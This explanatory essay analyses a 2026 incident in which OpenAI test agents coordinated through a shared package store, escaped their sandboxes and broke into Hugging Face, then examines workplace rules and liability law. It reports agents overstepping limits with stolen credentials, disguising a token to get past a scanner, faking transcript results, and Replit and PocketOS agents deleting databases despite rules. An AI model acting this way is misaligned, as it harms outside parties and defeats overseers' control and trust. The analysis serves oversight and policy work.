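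Sander and colleagues consider inconsistency between runs the main unsolved problem. The same team may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a developer who tests each task once learns less than the success rate suggests. There is also no general theory. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) argues that none of these studies gives a law for how success changes as a chain of agents gets longer, and that Kim and colleagues' model does not separate the size of a task from the arrangement of the agents.

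It may be easier to predict how a team will fail than how often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had agents, arranged in different ways, estimate probabilities. In one case, agents that criticised one another's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence became confident without checking the evidence they had received. The paper concludes that predicting the likely type of failure from a team's design "appears feasible", although a few case studies are thin support.

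### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, so they did not need a theory of agent teams to learn about it. But OpenAI reconstructed much of the board's history only after the attack, so it is important to separate what staff saw at the time from what they discovered later.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response that OpenAI describes |
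| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The store's failure, an unauthorised account and signs of administrator control | Took the store offline and replaced it |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest warning. The responders found that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, but staff discovered this only on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents used their control to run their own commands.

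The on-call staff can be partly defended, because the agents' task in ExploitGym is to break into software, and a normal run will probably set off security alarms. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts staff were handling or how many were harmless. But the test did not require agents in separate sandboxes to exchange messages, and the responders knew the agents were doing this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI seems to have made both mistakes. In June, staff had the important facts but failed to act on them and let the run continue. The May observation apparently never reached the right people, since the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board in early July. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight, argues that the results of checks on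 a system of agents must reach somebody who can act on them. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, but their observations did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests.

The response in July is a better example of a failure of foresight. Replacing the store, withdrawing the shared login and reporting the flaw to the store's maker were sensible repairs for a break-in. But agents could still read one another's entries in the new store, and OpenAI had closed particular routes without preparing for the agents to look for others. The agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart on 7 July.

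OpenAI's agents had already used other people's credentials at Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into the company in July. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face login token that somebody had exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository and to run a program on Hugging Face's servers that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between these incidents and the July attack, and does not say whether staff knew about the tokens at the time.

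OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, when it was easier to know what to look for. An earlier alert would also not have been enough, because staff had received one two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this new rule may matter more.

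### Predicting the kind of event

Nobody could reasonably have predicted on 27 June that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. That would have required knowing about software flaws that nobody had yet found and credentials that an agent would come across on 10 July. But staff could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would keep using shared storage to help one another get out of their sandboxes, because the agents were already doing it.

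For a decision about safety, the second kind of prediction is usually enough. Suppose that pausing a test costs $C$, that an attack would cost $H$, and that the pause would lower the probability of an attack by $d$. The pause is worthwhile if

$$d \times H > C$$

If an attack would cost 200 times as much as the pause, for example, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an attack by more than half a percentage point. The responders would not have needed to know which company the agents would attack or how they would get in.

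A sceptic could fairly object that broad warnings about agents misbehaving are easy to make, and that a company that paused for every one would never run a test. Hammond and colleagues correctly predicted that groups of agents might acquire dangerous abilities, but OpenAI could not have worked out from that what to change in its package store. It could have done so from the finding of 27 June, which identified where agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI could have given each agent its own storage, or at least kept the tests off until no agent could write where another could read. Private storage might not have stopped a single agent from escaping, but it would have prevented one agent's discovery from reaching hundreds of others through the store.

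The AWS employee's claim passes the same test. An engineer who expects an agent to make a bad change eventually can require a second approval without knowing which system the change would damage. Amazon added mandatory peer review after the outage, but could have done so earlier.

A developer who expects some agents to exchange notes still doesn't know whether to prepare for ten messages or 70,000, and the size of the event was a large part of what surprised Cotra. The safest way to find out is to increase the number of agents in stages, in a closed environment with shared storage and a planted note, and count the replies at each stage. If ten times as many agents leave a hundred times as many messages, the developer has a reason to stop before the next increase. OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents within days of restarting its tests.

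## Workplace rules written for people

Companies rarely try to predict everything an employee might do. They set rules and expect employees to apply them sensibly in situations nobody foresaw, so the rules can leave a lot out.

Suppose an engineer called Maria joins a software company. If a change comes from her account, her manager can assume that Maria made it and ask her why. She makes perhaps five changes a day, which gives colleagues time to notice a bad one. She doesn't want to lose her job. She knows without being told that finding a colleague's password on a sticky note doesn't entitle her to use it. When she is unsure, she asks, and if she saw somebody copying the customer list onto a private computer, she would probably tell someone.

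A rule for Maria can therefore be as short as "no changes this week". The same rule may not work on an agent, because some or all of these assumptions are false. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show this for four common rules.

### Approval by two people

According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon's agent Kiro acted without the usual second approval before the AWS outage because it had inherited an engineer's permissions.

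A company that lets a senior engineer skip a check is relying on that person's judgement and assuming that only that person uses the account. An agent doesn't gain the engineer's judgement by using the account. Gizmodo also reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. At that rate, an exemption meant for a few trusted people could soon cover many agent runs.

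Applying the approval rule to agents solves only part of the problem, because the rule also assumes that changes arrive at a human pace. If a review takes ten minutes, Maria's five changes take a colleague 50 minutes. An agent that proposes 100 changes would need almost 17 hours of review, so the colleague will start to skim. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes one remedy, which is to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. This can reveal reviewers who approve everything within seconds, in which case the second approval provides little assurance.

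Approval also depends on knowing who is asking. In July, one of OpenAI's agents was trying to get access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and had more than one stolen login token. Greenblatt and his colleagues report that it picked the token for the account that looked more established, because the dataset's owner would be more likely to approve the request.

### The code freeze

A code freeze makes people more careful when something surprises them. If Maria found an empty database during a freeze, she would probably leave it alone and ask somebody. The freeze on Replit's agent depended on the agent being ready to ask too. Instead, it guessed that its change would be safe and went ahead, although Lemkin was working with it and could have answered a question.

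The freeze also carried no penalty for the agent. A company can discipline an employee who ignores a freeze, but the agent had no job to lose, even if Lemkin stopped using Replit.

The closest thing to a penalty for a model is a low score in training or testing. OpenAI's agents responded to the prospect of a low score mostly by trying to hide what they had done. They expected a judge to read their transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. People also hide things when they fear punishment, so a company that adds penalties needs records the agents can't alter.

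### Written project rules

After deleting PocketOS's database, the agent quoted one of the rules it had broken. As Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the rule read "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them.

If an employee who has broken a rule can recite it, her manager can conclude that she knew it and will probably treat the breach as more serious. An agent's ability to quote a rule from its prompt shows only that the text was available, not that the rule influenced its decision to delete the volume.

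The rule named only version-control (Git) commands, but most employees would understand that it also ruled out deleting the database. The agent treated the deletion as a breach in its reply to Crane, so the model could evidently make this connection when asked. It apparently didn't make the connection, or didn't act on it, before the deletion. Better wording might therefore help less than one would hope.

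Some rules are so obvious that nobody writes them down. A gym, for example, doesn't normally have to tell its members not to remove one another from a waiting list. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes outside the permitted period. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

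### The witness who tells someone

Managers can't watch everybody, so they rely on employees to report serious wrongdoing. None of the agents on OpenAI's message board told a person about the attack. An employee who found stolen passwords would usually see reporting them as part of the job, even if the job description didn't mention it, and would know a manager or security team to contact.

The large number of agents should have made a report more likely. If each agent on the board had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, independently of the others, at least one report would have been almost certain. The agents' decisions wouldn't have been independent, because many were copies of the same model reading the same messages. Still, a company doesn't need every agent to report reliably. It could give agents a way to contact a person, tell them that reporting is part of every task, and test whether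 they do it. Somebody would also have to act on the reports, which OpenAI's staff failed to do with the alert in June.

### "There are no HOLDs"

One agent on the message board treated the lack of a HOLD as permission to use credentials it had obtained for a cloud computing service. The investigators paraphrased its reasoning as being that "there are no HOLDs" and that nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face.

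OpenAI's instructions didn't mention the cloud service, so using its credentials was out of scope. But under the group's rule, an agent could do anything that no other agent had claimed or blocked on the board. The agent checked only the group's rule, at least in the passage that the investigators published.

Several things could explain why the group's rule displaced OpenAI's. The agents received OpenAI's instructions once, at the start of transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long, while messages from the board kept arriving. Other agents, rather than people, answered questions. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate. Nobody has tested which of these mattered most.

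Some agents took the group's rules seriously even when it was inconvenient. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway. Another wrote "We should obey collective" when it was under pressure to give up its own chance of passing for the sake of an experiment.

A new warehouse worker may likewise learn from the crew that nobody wears a helmet, whatever the safety manual requires. But the worker also hears from managers and inspectors, and goes home to people who don't work there. The agents heard mainly from one another while the board was active.

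The board's rules also did little to protect outsiders. A hold protected one agent's work from other agents, and the owners of the stolen credentials couldn't post one. Rules that a group makes for itself tend to cover the harms its own members suffer, so it isn't very reassuring that the agents had rules and often followed them.

The "no HOLDs" passage is a single example, and the agent might have used the credentials whatever the board's rules were. But another agent gave up its plan to email a dataset's owner after a veto, so a hold might well have stopped this agent too.

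### The case for locks

Many security specialists would say that these companies relied on instructions when they needed technical controls. In *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, the adviser Guillaume Ross points out that telling an employee never to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't happen.

Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 698 cases in about six months in which an AI system did something covert, deceptive or unrequested. This doesn't show that agents break rules more often than people, because there is no matching count for employees.

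Companies have also adapted their rules to machines for years, giving automated programs their own accounts and restricted access. After losing his database, Grigorev added backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent itself.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, went further when it replaced its own IT help-desk software with an agent. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three levels.

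| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, with regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Changes to production, security or permissions | Nothing |

These limits don't depend on the agent fearing punishment or knowing when to ask. The case study is the company's own account and includes no error rate, but the approach is sensible.

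The specialists are largely right about three of the four rules. A company can require a second approval for everything an agent does, no matter who is using it. It can enforce a freeze by removing permission to change live systems, and it can protect a database against deletion even if the prompt allows it. It can't force an agent to report accurately on what happened in the same way, though monitoring can provide some of that information.

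### Harmless actions that add up

Software limits usually apply to one action at a time. Suppose a help-desk agent gives an employee access to the program for adding suppliers, and a month later lets the same employee approve payments. Each permission is routine and easy to revoke, but together they let the employee add a fake supplier and approve payments to it.

Accountants know about this combination, and a company can write software to block it. Combinations that nobody has thought of are much harder to block. Fifty permitted actions can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nearly all of these will be harmless, so a company can't ban them all.

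OpenAI's message board is a real example. Neither creating a folder in the package store nor looking at other agents' folders does any damage, so a filter that checked each command for damage would have blocked nothing. Somebody had to think about the agents as a group to choose private storage instead.

Software limits also have gaps, and a persistent agent may look for them. During the attack, one agent found that an automated scanner was rejecting its files because they contained a secret token, and reasoned that it should disguise the token. Most employees would take the rejection to mean that they shouldn't upload the token. So even a software limit works better on someone who understands and accepts its purpose.

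### What official guidance says about groups

American, Singaporean and allied cyber security agencies published guidance on AI agents in 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, has focused on agents' identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to help companies tell agents from people, control each agent's access, and link its actions to the person who authorised them. With its own identity, Kiro could have had narrower access rights than the engineer using it.

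Their draft consists mostly of questions, such as how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to keep logs that nobody can tamper with. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk planned for 10 November on NIST's next steps.

Booth and colleagues would begin with agents inside a company and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later. They don't discuss how agents influence one another. They come closest when they ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that one agent has combined from several places.

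Better identity checks would have helped only partly with OpenAI's message board. Many agents used the same login on the first store, so separate identities would have made it easier to trace who wrote what. But the successor on the later board handed out work by posting messages. An access system can block unauthorized file access, but it can't stop an agent from treating another agent's message as an instruction.

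IMDA says more about groups of agents. It published the first version of its framework in January, and in May it added a section on the risks of several agents working together, which covers miscoordination, conflict, collusion and the uncontrolled spread of agents within a company. IMDA warns that groups can behave in ways "that cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually", but adds that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of single agents.

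Much of IMDA's practical advice applies whether agents work alone or together. It says that people should remain accountable, and that companies should introduce agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. For OpenClaw, the program in Shapira and colleagues' study, IMDA recommends giving agents their own credentials. It also recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because agents may bypass or "forget" instructions in a prompt. IMDA concedes that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale.

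It also advises companies to use several OpenClaw agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. This limits the damage any one agent can do but creates more connections between agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, has separate sections on structural risks and accountability. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people is difficult to apply to automated systems, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Their main advice, according to the Directorate's summary, is to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks.

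In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out on their own, and to have a way to stop them when necessary.

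## Laws written for people

Suppose Maria did use the password on the sticky note, and it let her copy files from another company's server. A court could decide her case fairly easily, because she is a person who logged in intentionally and without the other company's permission. If that company then spent money securing its server, it could show that her login caused the expense and that anyone in her place would have expected it.

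Liability usually rests on some of these six elements: a legal person, an act, a state of mind, a lack of authorisation, causation and foreseeability. A legal person is anyone who can own property, owe duties and answer a lawsuit, which includes companies but not software. The state of mind may be intention, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) or negligence (failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the risk). Causation normally means that the harm would not have happened without the act, and foreseeability rules out liability for freak results. Maria supplies all six elements herself, but when an agent logs in, a program performs the act and a court has to look elsewhere for the state of mind.

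### The hacking statute and Hugging Face

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984. Its broadest offence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any that affect interstate commerce, such as the Hugging Face servers from which OpenAI's agents copied private files. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the Act would probably have prohibited these actions if a human had done them.

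It is less clear who accessed the servers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that an AI shopping assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He cited a definition of "whoever" from the criminal code's chapter on firearms. The CFAA has its own definition of "person", which ends with "legal or other entity". A lawyer could argue that an agent is an "other entity", but the argument would probably fail because everything else in the definition is a human being or an organisation.

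If an AI agent is legally a tool, a court has to decide who used it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because customers were letting Perplexity's assistant shop for them on Amazon's site. The assistant worked inside the customer's browser and sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which replied with instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

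No customer was using the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI built them, gave them their task and ran them, so under the ruling OpenAI seems to be the party that accessed the servers. But OpenAI never directed its agents to Hugging Face, whereas a shopper chooses to send an assistant to Amazon. The ruling also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Smith left open how much control a company must have over an agent for the agent's access to count as the company's own.

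Intention is the hardest element to prove. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into the test's target programs but had tried to keep them off the internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. It is also hard to find the company guilty, because its guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Even if an agent writes out a plan to use stolen credentials, that plan isn't an employee's intention.

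In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this, because one of the Act's offences requires only recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. The Act's exact wording makes this argument difficult.

| Provision | What the person must do | What must result |
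|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program or command | Damage that the person intended |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage that the person caused recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss |

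Under (a)(5)(B), the damage need only be caused recklessly, but the access must be intentional. The provision would therefore help against a hacker who meant to get in but not to break anything, but not much against a company whose staff didn't mean anyone to get in. "Damage" means an impairment of data or systems, so copying files may not be enough.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asks how OpenAI's case differs, since the Morris worm was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The difference is that Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that prosecutors did not also have to prove that he intended the damage. A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI's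 staff had seen agents break out in June and let the test continue, so they accepted that it would happen again. But accepting a known risk is normally recklessness, and the Act requires intention.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies may therefore face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may well make prosecution more likely, but it can't change what prosecutors must prove.

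Authorisation is the easiest element, and it depends on whether Hugging Face gave permission, not on what limits OpenAI set. Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* explains that the Ninth Circuit has allowed programs to collect data from public web pages but has found liability where someone got round a technical barrier. Agents that only read public pages on Hugging Face therefore probably broke no hacking law, but those that ran commands on its production systems had no permission to do so. The message board was on OpenAI's own package store, so building it did not intrude on anyone else's computer.

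On the public evidence, the case against OpenAI under the CFAA fails mainly for lack of intent. The open questions probably favour the company too, because American courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the defendant, and Smith applied this rule to Amazon's civil claim. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had ruled on how the Act applies to frontier AI models.

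Hugging Face could also sue under the Act if it lost at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating the break-in. It almost certainly spent more than that. But it would have to prove a violation, which again requires an intention to access the servers. The Act excludes civil claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim to argue that OpenAI built its agents carelessly.

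### Negligence

The law professor Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company exercise, OpenAI would have to pay for the harm even if it had hired, trained and supervised the employee well. The rule doesn't cover AI agents, because software owes no legal duties and so can't commit a legal wrong.

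If courts extended the rule to agents, they would have to decide which actions were part of the job. Weil writes that a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face is like the first case, because the agents were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had asked for. Alibaba's ROME looks more like the second case, because it mined cryptocurrency, which had no obvious connection to its task.

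As things stand, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's own people failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A defendant was negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. This is close to the calculation that a manager would make when deciding whether to pause a test.

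Weil thinks the relaxed safeguards are Hugging Face's best argument, but he doubts that relaxing them was unreasonable, because testing a less restricted model has benefits. He wrote this within days of OpenAI's first announcement. Hugging Face now has a better argument, which is that OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

Foreseeability also looks easier to establish than it did in July. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points out that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the ExploitGym paper, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different weakness from the one specified. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper. Still, using the wrong weakness in a test program is much less serious than attacking another company. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that more frequent incidents could make such breaches easier to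 call foreseeable.

Hugging Face would then have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the break-in. If it argued that OpenAI should not have let the agents share storage, OpenAI could answer that one persistent agent might have got in alone. Causation would be simple to prove if the complaint were about the agents' route to the internet, because no agent could have reached Hugging Face without one. A sensible lawyer would therefore base the claim on internet access, and the court might never have to decide whether the agents' working together contributed to the break-in.

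Many American states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which might exclude much of what Hugging Face spent. When Weil wrote, the company didn't seem inclined to sue.

### High prices without an agreement

OpenAI's agents did something that would be illegal for a person, but groups of agents can also cause harm through conduct that is legal for everyone. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements to restrain trade. If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and both keep their prices high without communicating, they have not broken the law, because they have made no agreement.

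In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would collude on prices. Their GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to one another, and nobody told them to collude.

In the experiment's market model, two sellers can have reason to keep prices high without communicating. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers compete fully, both charge about 1.47 and each earns 22 per round for every 100 potential customers. If both charge the price a monopolist would choose, about 1.93, each earns 34. A seller that secretly cuts its price to 1.66 earns 41 for one round. But if its rival responds by returning to the competitive price, both go back to earning 22. The seller that made the cut gains 7 once and then loses 12 in every later round,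 so a patient seller keeps its price high.

The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. A small change in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far above, and the researchers found that the agents' concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. The experiment shows that high prices can arise without anything a lawyer would call an agreement. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real shops, because GPT-4 is an old model and a simulated market leaves out a lot.

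California amended its competition law, effective January 2026, to deal with pricing software. The amendment, AB 325, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. An algorithm is common if two or more parties use it and it draws on competitors' data. When plaintiffs first file a case, they no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions by the defendants.

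This deals best with competitors that hand their pricing to one software supplier. It is less clear how it applies to two shops that each set up their own agent. If both agents run on the same language model, a court might call that model a common algorithm, but the main prohibition still requires an agreement, so silent coordination between separate agents probably remains legal. Regulators could run copies of both agents in a simulated market to see whether prices stay high, which they could never do with human sellers.

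### Three companies and a clinic

Several proposals would make it easier to hold someone responsible for what an agent does. Most were written with one agent or one company in mind, so they are worth testing on a harder case.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are three companies whose agents use the same public code repository. Alder's agent finds a clinic's password in an old file and adds it to a list of useful settings. Birch's agent writes a program that tries every password on the list. Cedar's agent, which is looking for medical statistics, runs the program and copies the clinic's patient records. Each company had tested its agent alone and told it to stay within its task. The clinic spends $900,000 dealing with the breach.

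One view is that existing law is good enough, because whoever deploys a tool is responsible for it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argues that the interests at stake in Amazon's case are basically property and contract, for which judges had developed principles long before the CFAA. This view works fairly well for Hugging Face, because one company ran all the agents and a court wouldn't need to work out which agent did what.

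The common law also has ways of dealing with several wrongdoers. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a companion, who couldn't tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both responsible unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. The rule depends on both hunters having been careless, so it doesn't help the clinic if Alder, Birch and Cedar all took reasonable care. The clinic then bears the loss itself. Supporters of existing law can reply, more convincingly with each publicised incident, that testing an agent by itself before giving it access to a shared repository no longer counts as reasonable care.

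In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI programs by objective standards, because the programs have no intentions. Courts could, for example, treat a program as though it intended the foreseeable results of what it did, or compare its conduct with that of a reasonable person. The people and companies that build and use the program would be responsible if it fell short. Without such standards, a company could lower the standard of care it owes by replacing an employee with software.

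This would largely close the gap in the Hugging Face case, at least for civil claims, because a person who logs in with a stolen credential plainly intends to get in. Sending someone to prison for an intention that nobody had is harder to justify. In the clinic's case, Cedar's agent used a password that nobody had given it, and Alder's agent published one, so both would probably fall short of the standard. The pricing agents meet it, though, because each did what a reasonable shop manager would do. The harm appears only when one looks at both agents together.

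The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, moves some way in this direction. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A court would need an objective measure of recklessness in a program, which Ayres and Balkin try to supply. The bill would also make developers liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowing this about its agents, since they were taking a hacking test.

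In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a user asks for them. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on agents without giving them rights. An agent built this way at Cedar would not have logged in to the clinic's system, so nobody would have needed to go to court.

Building an agent that obeys the law is difficult. OpenAI has a published specification for its models' behaviour, and Weil notes that the attack violated it. Many of the agents seem to have known that they were out of scope and carried on, so knowing the law might not have stopped them. An agent that obeys every law could also still keep prices high, since that is legal, or put customer records in a folder where another law-abiding agent publishes them without knowing what they are.

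Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Keepers of wild animals are already strictly liable, so someone injured by an escaped tiger doesn't have to show what was wrong with the cage. Plaintiffs harmed by AI would likewise no longer have to prove what reasonable care means. That is the hardest part of a negligence claim, because developers can't verify that their own models are safe and they hold most of the evidence.

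Strict liability would make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, but the clinic would still have a problem with causation, because it took all three agents to cause the breach. Suppose a court splits the $900,000 loss equally, so each company expects to pay $300,000. If any one of them could have prevented the breach for $400,000, the precaution would have been worthwhile overall, but no company would have paid for it alone. A court could instead let the clinic collect the full amount from any of the three. But if each company feared having to pay all of it, they might all buy the same precaution and spend $1.2 million to avoid a $900,000 loss. The best arrangement would charge the company that could have prevented the breach most cheaply, if a court could identify it.

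A reasonable objection to strict liability is that it would discourage tests that reveal dangerous abilities, like the one during which the Hugging Face attack happened. But strict liability would also give companies a reason to contain these tests better, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Under that bill, the clinic might look for a defect in each company's agent. If each agent worked as designed and only the combination was dangerous, the clinic would have trouble identifying the defective product.

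None of these proposals deals with the pricing agents, because customers have no general right to a competitive price. A legislature would first have to make some forms of coordination without communication illegal and explain how they differ from ordinary monitoring of a rival's prices.

### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

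The test was a search for statistics, so the argument that OpenAI recklessly ran a hacking exercise without safeguards doesn't apply here. The published accounts also describe a single agent and don't suggest that it needed help from others.

OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI reported the breach unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law suits a world with AI agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

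Australian law may be somewhat easier to apply to a company than American law. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A court can find a company at fault if its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence, without having to find that a particular employee had the intention. But a prosecutor would still have to attribute the access to an employee, an officer or an "agent" of the company. In the Code, "agent" has its older legal meaning of somebody who acts for another, and applying it to a program would be a considerable step.

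A parliamentary committee also questioned OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said its response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. He agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

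Kwon's admission matters for every liability proposal, because a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't sue. If victims discover only one breach in ten, a company that fully compensates them each time still pays for only a tenth of the harm. The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. Such a duty would probably do more than a stricter liability rule alone.

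### Other official action

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack without finding out whose model was responsible. OpenAI told it five days after it announced the break-in. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is meant to help with such cases. It would give NIST a year to write standards that help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and a company whose agents have escaped might not comply with them. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, to create independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents.

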